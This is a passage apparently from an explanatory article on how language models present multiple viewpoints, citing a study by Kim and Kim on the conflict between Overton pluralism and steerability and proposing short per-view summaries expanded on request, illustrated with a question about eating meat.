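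Kim and Kim didn't measure how much time readers lost or how well human experts would score, and newer models may do better. Their results still show a conflict between two of the aims, since a model that raters have rewarded for thorough answers may be good at Overton pluralism and bad at being steered.

Users can read less if a model gives a short summary of each view first and explains a view only when asked. For the question about eating meat, one 20-word sentence for each of the three views takes 15 seconds to read. A user who then opens one 130-word explanation finishes in under 50 seconds, half the time it takes to read the full answer. This works only if the model keeps its explanation to the view the user chose, which the models in Kim and Kim's test usually failed to do.
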